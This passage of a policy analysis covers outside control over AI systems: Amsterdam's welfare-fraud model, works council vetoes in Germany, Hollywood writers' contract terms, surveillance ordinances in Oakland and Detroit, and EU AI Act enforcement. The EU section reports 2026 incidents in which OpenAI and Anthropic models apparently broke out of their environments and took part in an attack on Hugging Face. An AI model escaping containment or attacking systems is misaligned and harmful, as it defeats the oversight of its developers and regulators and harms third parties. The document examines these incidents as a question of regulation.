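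Benefit recipients are well placed to judge which burden matters more, but the Participation Council had stopped taking part after six months. An adviser that leaves a project it opposes loses its say over later choices of this kind, though it may appear to endorse the project if it stays.

The city's data scientists then reweighted the training data, giving less weight to past cases in which applicants with non-Western nationalities had made errors and more to those involving Western nationalities. In tests, this removed most of the nationality gap. In 2023 the city ran the model on nearly 1,600 real applications, and the bias reappeared in the opposite direction. The model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others, and 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

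Smart Check also led to more investigations, and Lighthouse Reports found that it was barely better than the old process at picking applications that deserved investigation. The city, however, reported that Smart Check appeared to perform better than the old process, with fewer false alarms, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The disagreement is hard to settle because the journalists' accounts differ on whether caseworkers reviewed the same applications alongside the model.

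Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot in late November 2023. He later explained that an algorithm with enormous bias would have been very difficult to justify, and that other parties would rightly have objected. Earlier that month, Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had also recommended ending the pilot. The elected city council learned of the project only in March 2023, after the city had been developing it for years, and agreed with the alderman's decision in April 2024.

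The city stopped Smart Check 20 months after the Participation Council asked it to. Most of this looks like luck in Barry's sense, because Smart Check's developers already knew that the city would cancel it if they could not correct the bias. The Council's warnings may have made the alderman more cautious, and the city wrote in its account that citizen participation played a crucial role. But it also wrote there that the alderman stopped because discrimination could not be ruled out. If the Council had held a veto, the city would not have run the pilot.

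After the model was stopped, caseworkers resumed the screening, although the city's own analysis had found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, agreed that the old system discriminated too and said the Council had always maintained this. Advisers who can comment only on a proposed model have little chance to fix the process it would replace.

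The Participation Council did not last much longer. On 12 December 2023 the mayor and aldermen proposed repealing the ordinance that had established it, and the city council agreed (official notice, *intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam*, Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). No known evidence links the repeal to Smart Check. An ordinance from Gemeente Amsterdam (2025) sets out the tasks of a new council of welfare clients, which may also advise the city without being asked but cannot make it follow that advice.

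### Do agencies record only harmless input?

Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, argue that agencies' paperwork helps to explain why consultation rarely changes public systems. An agency decides how it will document participation before it meets anyone, for example by counting meetings and sorting comments into themes. These categories can accommodate a question about data security, but not a demand that the system not be built or testimony that it continues a long history of injustice. The agency can then truthfully report that it consulted the community, even though its records omit what would have constrained it most. Pandey and Saxena call this the "legibility trap", drawing on the political scientist James Scott's work on how states simplify what they govern.

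They tested the idea on 22 documents: eight about a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, seven about facial recognition in Detroit, and seven about Oakland, where the city council must consider a citizens' commission's advice before approving surveillance technology. Both researchers read all the documents and applied five codes. Their worked example is a passage from Allegheny County's answers to frequently asked questions, which calls community engagement a "priority" and mentions six project meetings.

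| Code | What the researchers looked for | What they found in the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Voice representation | Who speaks | The county; no affected family |
| Input language | Words for the public's contribution | "Priority", and the number of meetings |
| Decision language | Reasons for the agency's decision | None here; elsewhere in the document, accuracy |
| Structural position | Where the public's views appear | A prominent place, but only for the procedure |
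| Absence markers | Views that people expressed elsewhere and the document omits | What anyone said at the meetings |

Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has scored families when someone calls Allegheny County's hotline to report possible child maltreatment. The county's process evaluation names agency staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge as stakeholders. Pandey and Saxena found no document that listed the scored families as participants. When people at the community meetings discussed whether the tool would collect new data, presenters replied that it used only data the county already owned. In separate research, affected families had objected that the tool treats poverty as a sign of bad parenting, but the official documents never mention the county considering this objection.

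Frontline staff had more effect on outcomes. Pandey and Saxena cite a 2022 study in which the algorithm alone would have produced a 20 percent disparity between the rates at which the county investigated reports about Black and white children. Workers reduced it to 9 percent by using their own judgement. Unlike anyone at the community meetings, they had authority over individual cases.

Detroit's police department began using facial recognition in 2017, under a contract signed without public input or the city council's approval. Civil rights groups later organised against it, and members of the public testified when the council voted to extend the contract in September 2020. Tawana Petty, an organiser, told the council that the city was using a racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. Councilmember James Tate defended the contract, saying that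 victims of crime wanted every available tool. Pandey and Saxena argue that, in its deliberations, the council treated a charge of racial injustice as one preference to weigh against another.

Petty later said she was "beyond exhausted". Pandey and Saxena argue that repeated appeals without a real answer harm people by wearing down their ability to act politically, regardless of what the system itself does to them. One organiser's words can't show how common this is, but agencies rarely count this harm from consultation, which falls on the people who take part most persistently.

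### How far the evidence supports the claim

The evidence for the legibility trap is strongest in Allegheny County, where readers can check that the documents omit the families' main objection. But Pandey and Saxena chose three American cases because each showed a different version of the mechanism they had in mind, so the cases can illustrate the idea well but can't establish how often agencies behave this way. The researchers settled their disagreements by discussion and did not report how often they had agreed.

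Documents also don't reliably show what officials knew. Vaithianathan led one of the county's reports on developing the tool and co-wrote the research in which families raised their objection, so someone close to the project knew about the objection by 2019, even if the official record doesn't mention it. Officials may have discussed and rejected the objection, or changed something without saying so. Only interviews or internal records could show whether they did either.

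Detroit fits the theory less well. In their summary of the case, Pandey and Saxena list opposition to the contract among the things officials documented. The evidence from the hearing comes from a local radio station's report, so it reflects the journalist's choices as well as the council's actions. It also suggests that council members heard the demand to end the contract and voted against it, so better records would not have changed the vote. Pandey and Saxena could have tested the theory more directly by comparing a July 2019 draft of the police department's facial recognition policy with a 2019 version of the policy itself, since the collection includes both. Differences between the two might have shown whether public pressure had won any restrictions.

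Amsterdam is a clearer counterexample to the strong form of the claim. The Participation Council rejected the whole project, and the city's account records this advice and the reasons for it. The account covers events up to the project's end, when the city had little to lose by admitting the objection. But the Council had put its advice in writing in March 2022, so the city knew about the objection when it went ahead, and the Council had no authority to stop it.

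These cases are consistent with a weaker version of the claim, which is that agencies find it easier to act on input that improves a system than on input that rejects it. Their records often reflect this. The participation ledger could have the same weakness because it links contributions to changes. Unless the agency agreed to it, a demand to abandon a project would have no linked change and might look like an unfinished entry. Agencies could correct for this by publishing every request to stop a project with their answer. Pandey and Saxena recommend documenting such demands, but they also argue that outsiders need legal authority before the consultation begins.

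They say a well-designed participatory process would prove them wrong if it gave a community real accountability over a deployed public AI system without any outside legal authority. They found no such case in the literature they reviewed, though they don't describe a systematic search for one.

### Votes that shaped a food-donation algorithm

A project at 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity, comes close to such a case. The charity collects surplus food from businesses and has volunteers deliver it to organisations that serve people in need. It has to decide which organisation gets each donation, and a nearby one may need the food less than a distant one. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee and co-authors (2019) had donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff design an algorithm to help with this choice.

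Each participant first built a model of their own views. They compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in factors such as travel time, local poverty and how recently they had received a donation, and software learned a pattern from their choices. Participants could also write their own scoring rules. When a new donation arrives, each person's model ranks the possible recipients, and the algorithm combines the rankings using a Borda count, which gives more points for a higher place.

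Suppose three shelters are eligible, and a first place earns two points, a second place one and a third place none. Three models rank the shelters A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. Shelter A gets six points (3 × 2), B gets seven (3 × 1 + 2 × 2) and C gets two (2 × 1). B wins because every model ranks it first or second, even though most rank A first. Participants also chose how much weight each group's votes should have, and gave the most to the charity's staff.

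Participants thought that their models represented them well, and by the researchers' measures, the algorithm distributed donations more fairly than the staff had. The participants' votes affected the algorithm's objective, which only a few of the projects in Delgado and colleagues' review let stakeholders influence. No official had to summarise participants' comments or decide which ones to accept, because the algorithm counted every vote. An organisation can therefore let participants shape the core of a system without being legally required to.

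The case does not meet Pandey and Saxena's test, since 412 Food Rescue is a charity, not a public agency. The charity also had much less reason to resist than Detroit's police did. Its staff took part in the design, and the algorithm only recommends recipients, so a dispatcher can still choose a different one. The charity could also stop using the algorithm. Participants cannot express every objection through the method, since no ranking of the shelters conveys the view that no algorithm should allocate food.

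## Vetoes held by workers and local communities

A veto lets its holder refuse a system outright without proposing a better one, which the votes that shaped Pittsburgh's donation algorithm did not allow. German works councils, Hollywood's screenwriters and some American cities have legal rights that come close to a veto over certain AI systems, but these rights are often narrower than the word "veto" suggests.

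### The consent of a German works council

A works council is a body that employees elect to represent them at their workplace. It is separate from trade unions and from workers' seats on some company boards. Section 87(1) no. 6 of Germany's Works Constitution Act gives the council a right of co-determination over technical devices "designed to monitor" employees' behaviour or performance, which means that the employer cannot introduce or use such a device without the council's agreement.

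The courts treat a device as "designed" to monitor employees if it is capable of doing so, whatever the employer intends. The leading recent case is the *Beschluss vom 16. Juli 2024* (2024) of Germany's Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht), which concerned headsets at a clothing store with more than 200 employees. All the headsets shared one channel, so managers could listen to the staff at any time. The system recorded nothing. Employees picked up a different headset each day, but managers could still recognise them by their voices, their names or the rota. The court held that a device need only be objectively capable of collecting information about an employee's behaviour or performance, even if it stores nothing.

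The court did not count the connection data visible to the company's IT office in Dublin, because nobody could link a headset to a person. Monitoring a group counts only if the pressure reaches its individual members, as in an earlier case about teams of six to eight people paid by joint output.

Many AI tools would meet this test. A chatbot that logs each employee's prompts through company accounts probably needs the council's consent, even if no manager opens the log. A tool that reports only a large department's total use probably does not need it.

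The store's works council still lost because the Dublin office maintained the headsets for every store. The court held that the right therefore belonged to the company's central works council, which had agreed to the headsets in 2021. A technical need for uniform rules can move the right to the central council, but an employer's wish for them is not enough. Companies often run AI software centrally, so the council closest to the affected employees may be unable to refuse it.

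Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), a law firm's overview for employers, lists other rights that AI can trigger. An employer needs the council's approval for general criteria for assessing staff and for guidelines on whom to hire, transfer or dismiss, which could cover a tool that filters employees for redundancy. The council's rights over AI as such are weaker, since section 90 requires the employer to inform and consult it about plans to use AI but does not let it block them.

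### What happens when the two sides disagree

Suppose a call centre wants software that scores every agent's calls for friendliness and keeps the scores for a year, but the works council refuses. Either side can then take the dispute to a conciliation committee, which has equal numbers of members from each side and an independent chair. A labour court appoints the chair if the two sides cannot agree on one.

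If each side appoints three members, the first vote, in which the chair takes no part, may well end three to three. The committee then resumes its discussion and votes again with the chair, who can break the tie. If each side votes as a bloc, the employer's side, the council's side and the chair each have a third of the voting power on the Banzhaf index, because any two of them can outvote the third. The committee's decision takes the place of an agreement between the employer and the council. For example, the committee might allow the scores to be used for training but not for discipline, and require the call centre to delete them after 90 days. Either side has two weeks to challenge the decision in court on the ground that the committee exceeded its powers.

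The council's veto is therefore temporary. It stops the employer from deciding alone, but the committee can approve a system that the council still opposes. The committee must consider the interests of both the business and the employees, so the council probably has a better chance of winning limits on a system than a ban. Delay also gives the council bargaining power, since an employer in a hurry may accept limits to avoid going to the committee.

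The council may not organise a strike, so it has to rely on the courts if the employer goes ahead anyway. According to Covington, a court can forbid a rollout or suspend a system already in use, and may find that employees did not have to follow instructions based on it. These remedies mostly apply to future conduct. In *Mitbestimmung* (2021), the Bundesarbeitsgericht held that a council can demand an end to the violation but not the reversal of its consequences. The call centre would have to stop the scoring, but the council could not use this claim to undo bonus decisions already based on the scores.

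The act also requires the employer to pay for some of the expertise a council needs. The employer bears the costs of the conciliation committee and must supply the documents the council needs for its work. A council can normally call in an outside expert only if its duties require one. When a council has to assess AI, the act presumes that an expert is necessary, although the council and the employer must still agree on the details.

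### ChatGPT on private accounts

A case in Hamburg in January 2024 tested the limits of these rights. A medical technology manufacturer let its employees voluntarily use ChatGPT and similar tools through private accounts at their own expense, and published guidelines for this on its intranet. The works council sought a temporary injunction to prohibit the tools and remove the guidelines (Fingerle and Schubert, 2024).

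The Hamburg Labour Court found no right of co-determination. Its reasons appear in Employment Law Worldview's *Does permitting the use of AI in employment call the works council*:

- **Monitoring.** The employer could not see the accounts, so it did not know who used ChatGPT, when or for what. Employees had to disclose work done with AI, but that rule was not a function of the software.
- **Conduct.** Councils have a say over rules for orderly behaviour at work but not over how employees do the work itself, and the court considered ChatGPT a work tool.
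- **Health.** The court saw no concrete threat to employees' mental health.

The employer still had to inform and consult the council under section 90. The result might have been different if employees had used company accounts, which an employer can generally inspect. A council could therefore refuse a chatbot used through company accounts but not the same chatbot used for the same work through employees' own accounts.

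This distinction makes sense in a law about surveillance, because an employer cannot watch people through accounts it cannot open, but it makes much less sense as a way to control AI. Private accounts do not help employees who fear that the chatbot will eventually replace them. They may also be worse in other respects, since the employer cannot check whether staff paste confidential data into them. The decision came from a court of first instance in urgent proceedings, so other courts may rule differently.

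### How much councils use their rights

Few German workplaces have used these rights to set rules for AI. RUB/IGM, a joint office of Ruhr University Bochum and the union IG Metall, writes in its guide to a model works agreement that AI is spreading quickly but only a fraction of workplaces have their own rules on it. That probably understates councils' influence, because older agreements can cover new systems. The clothing retailer and its central council, for example, signed a general agreement on information technology in 2018 and added the headsets to it three years later. But many workplaces have no works council.

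Some councils also lack the knowledge to use the rights they have. In Austria, an employer needs the works council's consent for control systems that touch on human dignity. Eurofound's *Works councils oppose electronic surveillance* reports that councils and employees there do not fully use the law, often because they lack expertise. Germany's presumption in favour of an AI expert addresses this problem, but a council must still recognise that a product contains AI before it asks for an expert.

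The evidence for German councils' power is mainly legal, since courts can stop a system that lacks the necessary consent. It is much less clear how often councils win changes that employers did not want, and none of the findings above provides a rate.

Even a well-advised works council can negotiate only for its own workplace or company, and a software vendor with thousands of customers has little reason to redesign a product for one of them. Klengel (2026), who directs a labour law institute linked to the unions, writes in *Heute diskutieren über die Lösungen von morgen* that councils do their best to reduce the risks of AI but will need standards set above company level.

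### Attempts to narrow the German right

Parliament can change a works council's rights by amending the act, but an employer cannot abolish them. An employer can cancel a monitoring agreement with three months' notice, but the old terms continue to apply until a new agreement or a committee decision replaces them.

The governing coalition wants to make it easier and faster to introduce AI at work while respecting co-determination, and expects employers' associations and unions to develop proposals, according to Covington. Employers have pressed for reform because they consider co-determination too slow and in some respects too far-reaching, Rhein-Zeitung's *Arbeitgeber* (2026) reported in September. IG Metall replied a day later that works councils protect employees' health and rights and should become stronger (Rhein-Zeitung's *IG Metall* (2026)). By December the two sides had a joint position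 on AI's economic opportunities but not on co-determination, according to *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026).

The *Stellungnahme zur Mitbestimmung* (2023) from Bitkom, the digital industry's association, had already asked parliament to limit the right to cases in which an employer actually uses data for monitoring. Employers have a reasonable complaint, because a tool with a harmless log can need the same consent as one built to rank employees. But under Bitkom's rule the clothing retailer could probably have handed out the headsets first, and the council would have had to show later that managers were using them to check on staff. The council would lose much of its control over the launch and would need evidence held mostly by the employer to regain it.

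### What Hollywood's writers can refuse

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), the union of American film and television writers, gets its rights from a contract with the studios rather than from a statute. The current contract runs from May 2026 to May 2030 and, according to the WGA's summary, preserves all the AI protections the union negotiated in 2023 after a strike of nearly five months.

Some of those protections let an individual writer refuse to use AI. GameSpot's *Everything Hollywood Writers Got In Their New Contract* noted that the 2023 terms let a writer choose to use AI with the company's consent. The company cannot require a writer to use it. This gives the writer binding control over whether AI becomes part of their work, a small but important decision.

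The union has much less control over training data. Under the contract text from the WGA (2026), a studio must notify the union in writing if it licenses scripts to an outside company, for payment, to train a publicly available commercial AI system that generates new material. The union can then ask for a meeting to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers, but the studio can refuse to give writers a share of the fee, and the licence stays in force.

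The clause also sets no deadline for the notice and does not require the studio to send it before granting the licence. It does not apply when a studio trains its own model, deals with an affiliated company or licenses scripts for a system that the public cannot use. The union can request meetings twice a year about studios' use of generative AI, but confidentiality agreements may prevent it from telling members what it learns.

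If a studio breaks the contract, the union can file a grievance and take it to arbitration. It also keeps its legal right to seek the information it needs to enforce the AI terms. An arbitrator could find that a studio had failed to give notice, but a licence on poor terms does not in itself violate the notice clause. The union may also be able to challenge the use of writers' existing work for AI training, an ability that DLA Piper (2023) notes the 2023 agreement preserved, but it cannot veto that use. Unlike a German works council, the union can threaten a strike when the contract ends, but it may have to wait until 2030.

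### Oakland's commission and its city council

Residents of Oakland, California, gained a formal role in decisions on surveillance technology after they organised against the Domain Awareness Center, a surveillance project at the city's port. The city created the Privacy Advisory Commission in January 2016. Under a later ordinance, a city department must submit a proposal to acquire surveillance technology to the commission for review and then get the city council's approval.

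The commission has only a consultative role, because the council has binding control over the police department's purchases and can approve a technology that the commission opposes. Before approving a purchase, the council must consider the commission's recommendation and determine that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs and that civil liberties and civil rights are safe. Those who want the technology bear the burden of justifying it, and the police may not buy it if the council does nothing. In Detroit, by contrast, the police acquired facial recognition in 2017 without asking their council.

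The ordinance also requires yearly reports on the technology in use. The commission and the council can use these reports to notice when a system's use has changed, but reporting alone does not end the use of any system.

It is harder to show how often this process has changed a decision. Pandey and Saxena found that the city's documents record the number of acquisitions reviewed, but that number does not show how many the council refused or altered. The council's 2019 ban on facial recognition in city departments was a clear restriction on police technology, but it shows the council's authority more than the commission's.

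In practice, the commission's weakness was getting information, because it had nine civilian volunteers and no full-time staff to collect documents from city departments. If each volunteer gave five hours a week, together they would provide about as much time as one full-time employee, and that time would also have to cover hearings and technical research. In a 2021 lawsuit, the advocacy group Secure Justice alleged that the police and the City Attorney's Office had broken the ordinance by withholding documents the commission had requested. If the allegation is right, the police could weaken the commission's review without challenging its legal role.

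Missing documents weaken the city council's veto too, because its members may approve a licence-plate reader without knowing how long the police keep the data or who can search it.

### Detroit's emergency exception

Detroit passed the Community Input Over Government Surveillance ordinance in 2021, after years of protest against police facial recognition. It requires a public hearing and a council vote before the city deploys a new surveillance technology. The council had extended the facial recognition contract the previous September, before these requirements existed.

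The ordinance contains an exception for emergencies, which it calls "exigent circumstances". According to Pandey and Saxena, the exception lets the police department continue or expand its use of surveillance without the usual council approval, and the department decides what counts as an emergency. The approval process then moves to a closed session. Tawana Petty, the organiser who had testified against facial recognition, warned that repeated extensions could cancel out the policy.

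Some exception for emergencies is hard to avoid, because a city searching for a kidnapped child cannot wait weeks for a public hearing. The risk depends on who defines the emergency and how it ends. If a 30-day authorisation could be renewed in private twelve times, the police could use a new system for about a year before the public had a say. A safer rule would define emergencies narrowly, end the use automatically after a short period, and require a public vote for any extension.

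The Oakland and Detroit ordinances both allow exceptions, and supporters of Oakland's criticised its emergency clause as a way around the rules. Detroit's version is weak mainly because the department that wants to use the technology decides when the exception applies.

### Control through ownership of data

Communities can also gain control by owning something that a developer needs. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, built speech recognition for the Māori language using recordings that speakers had contributed. It holds the recordings under a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori principle of guardianship. Others may use them only with permission and for purposes that benefit Māori.

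Te Hiku is a developer when it builds its own software and an overseer when another company wants the recordings, because it can block their use as training data. It does not need to persuade a regulator or win a vote, since the company cannot use the recordings unless Te Hiku agrees. Hollywood's writers are in the opposite position because the studios usually own the scripts. This helps to explain why a studio that sells a licence notifies the writers' union rather than asking for its consent.

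This veto would be strong if one community held nearly all the usable recordings of a language, but weak if a developer could collect as many hours from broadcasts and websites instead. The licence also covers only the recordings, so it gives Te Hiku no say over a speech model trained on other data, even if that model handles Māori badly. Once a company has a copy, Te Hiku would have to discover any misuse and enforce the licence, which could be expensive.

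### How the cases score

The scores below are judgements based on the checklist for real power. Each score is for an arrangement's strongest right over AI or surveillance.

| Question | German works council | Writers Guild | Oakland | Detroit | Te Hiku Media |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Medium: systems that can monitor staff | Medium: a writer's own use of AI; only notice of training licences | Strong: the city's surveillance technology | Medium: new technology, outside emergencies | Weak: its own recordings |
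| Timing | Strong: before launch and during use | Medium: before a writer uses AI, but possibly after a licence | Strong: before purchase, with yearly reports | Medium: before deployment, outside emergencies | Strong: before anyone receives the data |
| Information | Strong: documents and an AI expert | Medium: notices and confidential meetings | Weak: alleged withholding of documents | Medium: public hearings, but closed emergency sessions | Medium: knows its data, but may not see later misuse |
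| Resources | Medium: the employer pays, but skills vary | Strong: a permanent union with its own income | Weak: nine volunteers without full-time staff | Medium: a paid council, but unpaid organisers | Medium: its own technical staff, but costly lawsuits |
| Enforceability | Strong: courts can suspend a system | Medium: arbitration, but only of the contract's terms | Medium: lawsuits | Weak: police define emergencies | Medium: can refuse access, then must enforce a licence |
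| Revocability | Strong against the employer; parliament can change the act | Medium: secure until 2030 | Medium: the council can amend its ordinance | Medium: the council can amend its ordinance | Strong: the owner keeps the data |

Adding up the scores would be misleading, because strength on one question often cannot make up for weakness on another. The German council has the best set of scores, but in Hamburg its other strengths did not matter once the court found that the system was outside the council's scope. Oakland's rule, by contrast, covers a wide range of technology, but its reviewers lack the staff to find out what they are approving.

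Oakland could copy the German approach to resources without giving the commission a veto. The department that proposes a technology could pay for an independent expert whom the commission chooses. The city could also bar the council from voting until the commission has received the documents it requested. Police would then have a reason to hand over documents, because withholding them would delay the purchase.

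## Regulators that can order a change

A regulator with authority over a developer can order a change to the product for everyone who uses it, whereas a works council can refuse software only at its own company. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained this kind of authority over general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and which other companies build into their products.

The duties it enforces come from the EU's AI Act and had already applied for a year. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every developer of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of the most advanced models must also address systemic risks, such as help with weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

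### What the Commission can demand

Under *Article 91* of the act, the Commission can request a developer's technical documents and any other information it needs to check compliance, and the developer must supply them. The request must give a reason and a deadline, and mention the fines for a misleading answer.

*Article 92* lets the AI Office, the European Commission's department for AI, test a model itself if the documents were not enough to judge compliance or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a set of procedural rules adopted in July, lets the Commission ask for the model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the testers did, which makes it harder for the developer to learn the tests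 and correct only those answers. It may appoint independent experts, and it must consider any contracts they have had with developers in the previous 12 months.

Under *Article 93*, the Commission may request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses, so a request is more than consultation. If the developer offers in talks to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.

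The wording of Article 93 could be a problem because the Commission may have to test a model before it can order a safety fix. The article's compliance clause names the articles on documentation, copyright and legal representatives, but not Article 55, which contains the safety duties for the most advanced models. A separate clause covers measures to reduce risk, but it applies only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The clause on withdrawing a model has no such condition of its own.

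In an emergency, the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. The Commission must show a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and have initial evidence of an infringement. This power is the nearest thing the EU has to a veto over a model's release. A developer might challenge it in court, because the Commission wrote the rule under clauses that authorise it to set procedures, and Article 93 doesn't mention interim orders.

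Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the act's rules, withholds information, refuses access to a model or ignores a measure under Article 93. The maximum fine is €15 million or, if the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous year exceeded €500 million, 3 percent of that turnover. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

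These powers amount to binding control over the model's availability in Europe, but the Commission can't switch a model off. A developer that ignored a withdrawal request would keep selling until fines or courts made it stop. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments, which would grow for as long as the developer refused, but sets no rate for them.

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls technical talks with developers a "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases in which talks aren't enough. Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models* reports that Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, has said the office might restrict a model in "extreme cases".

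### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary on unreleased models, reports that more than 30 developers received one, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Commission did not publish the list of recipients.

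In October, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the summer's break-ins by their models. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office judged these insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which cites Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. One question was whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

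The formal requests improved the Commission's position because a company can be fined for leaving something out of its answer, whereas it can choose what to leave out of documents it volunteers. California's attorney general, by contrast, had to sue OpenAI while still seeking a full list of incidents.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. These could open in December or be delayed until January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A Commission spokesperson said it had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies. That was the position on 6 December, 138 days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The Commission can test a model or ask for safeguards without opening proceedings, but it is not known to have used either power.

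### Does the act cover a model in testing?

OpenAI and Anthropic may be able to argue that the incidents fall outside the act. Its definition of a general-purpose model, which Springlex's *Article 89 Monitoring actions* reproduces, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Huxiu cites two more definitions that support this argument. A provider, the act's word for a developer, is someone who places a model on the market, which the act defines as supplying it in the EU for the first time. On this reading, the duties to test a model, secure it and report serious incidents begin only when it is released.

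The facts of the Hugging Face case help this argument, since OpenAI's technical report found that an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the attack, as Andrš (2026) notes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*. But Andrš argues that developers can't assume a model is exempt from the act just because it stays in-house.

One reason to agree with Andrš is that some duties clearly begin before a model's release. The European Commission says that a developer must notify it upon learning that the model under development is one of the most advanced. That duty would make little sense if the act did not cover any model until its release. A developer could answer that the duty applies only to models it intends to sell, which would still exclude a pure research model.

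People familiar with the matter gave Bloomberg a different argument, which focuses on the company rather than the escaped model. They said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. OpenAI and Anthropic already have duties to assess risks because they sell advanced models, but the Commission would have to connect the break-ins to those duties. That would be fairly easy if a released model took part in an attack, or if the same faulty security also protected released models.

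Whether an incident must be reported could therefore depend on details that have little to do with how dangerous it was. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that OpenAI's incident was reportable under the act but that future ones may not be. OpenAI did tell the AI Office about its incident. The narrow reading fits the act's definitions better, but the broad one fits its aim of preventing large-scale harm, and EU courts consider both wording and purpose.

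Even if the Commission won, ordering a developer to withdraw a model from the market would be a poor remedy when the model was never on the market. The useful orders would cover test environments, monitoring and employees' access to experimental models. Those are measures to reduce risk, so the Commission would probably need to complete an evaluation before ordering them.

### Orders that stopped or deleted a system

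Other regulators have acted on AI systems directly, and some of them changed behaviour within a day.

| Case | What the regulator did | How soon behaviour changed |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, California, November 2026 | Barred driverless cars from freeways | Almost at once |
| ChatGPT, Italy, March 2023 | Ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy | About a day to suspend the service, four weeks to change it |
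| Everalbum, United States, 2021 | Required the company to delete its facial recognition models | Within 90 days of the final order, but nearly four years after the company began using the photos |
| Rite Aid, United States, December 2023 | Banned facial recognition in its stores for five years and required deletion of models | No immediate change, since the stores had stopped using it in 2020 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, European Commission, 2026 | Requested information | No ordered change by 6 December |

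California issued its order on 11 November, after several Waymo cars entered a freeway construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, though the order applied only in California, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). Waymo had already paused such rides once that year and might have done so again without an order, but in California the order required it.

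The state could move quickly because a company needs its permission to run driverless cars on public roads. The company has to satisfy the regulator before it can resume, and it loses money while it waits, so a regulator with this power doesn't have to prove a violation, impose a fine and hope that the company reacts. The order was also narrow enough that Waymo's cars kept running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week.

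Stopping a system can also cause harm. Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers. The overall figure doesn't show whether that advantage holds on freeways, but if it does, passengers who switch to cars with human drivers may be in more danger than before.

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced that, under data protection law, OpenAI must temporarily stop processing the data of people in Italy. It saw no legal basis for using so much personal data in training and no check on users' ages. OpenAI suspended ChatGPT in Italy within about a day. The authority then set conditions, and the service returned on 28 April with an age check for Italian users, fuller privacy information and a form for Europeans to object to the use of their data in training.

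Under threat of losing a national market, OpenAI changed the product in four weeks, but it did not have to retrain or delete the model. The authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, more than 20 months after the suspension, and OpenAI said it would appeal.

The authority has also acted against smaller and more distant companies. In February 2023 it ordered the maker of Replika, a companion chatbot, to stop processing Italians' data, partly because of risks to children. In January 2025 it gave the same order to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which had told the authority that it did not operate in Italy and was not subject to European law. Regulators have more difficulty enforcing an order against a company like DeepSeek than against one with European offices and paying customers.

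American deletion orders go further, covering models and algorithms as well as data, but they come later. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, had misled users about facial recognition and kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts. Its 2021 order required the company to delete photos and the models it had developed with users' photos. In 2022 the FTC required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms derived from data that its Kurbo app had unlawfully collected from children, and to pay $1.5 million.

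Deletion takes away the model a company built from unlawful data, which the company could keep if it only paid a fine. But deletion works best on a small model clearly linked to that data. If one of 10,000 sources for a large language model were unlawful, deleting the model might destroy years of mostly lawful work, and retraining it without that source could cost hundreds of millions. A regulator would hesitate to demand either, and the developer would know that. Everalbum, WW and Rite Aid also all settled, so their cases don't show how a large AI developer with good lawyers would respond.

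### What a fine is worth to a developer

A fine can change behaviour before anyone pays it, if a developer expects it to cost more than the violation gains. The expected cost is:

expected penalty = chance of detection × chance of a sanction after detection × fine

Under the AI Act, a developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion faces a fine of up to 3 percent of that turnover, or €600 million. If the Commission detects half of all violations and punishes one in five of those it detects, a violation has a 10 percent chance of being punished, and the expected penalty is at most €60 million. With a cap of $1 million per violation, like the one in California's SB 53, the expected penalty at the same 10 percent chance is at most $100,000.

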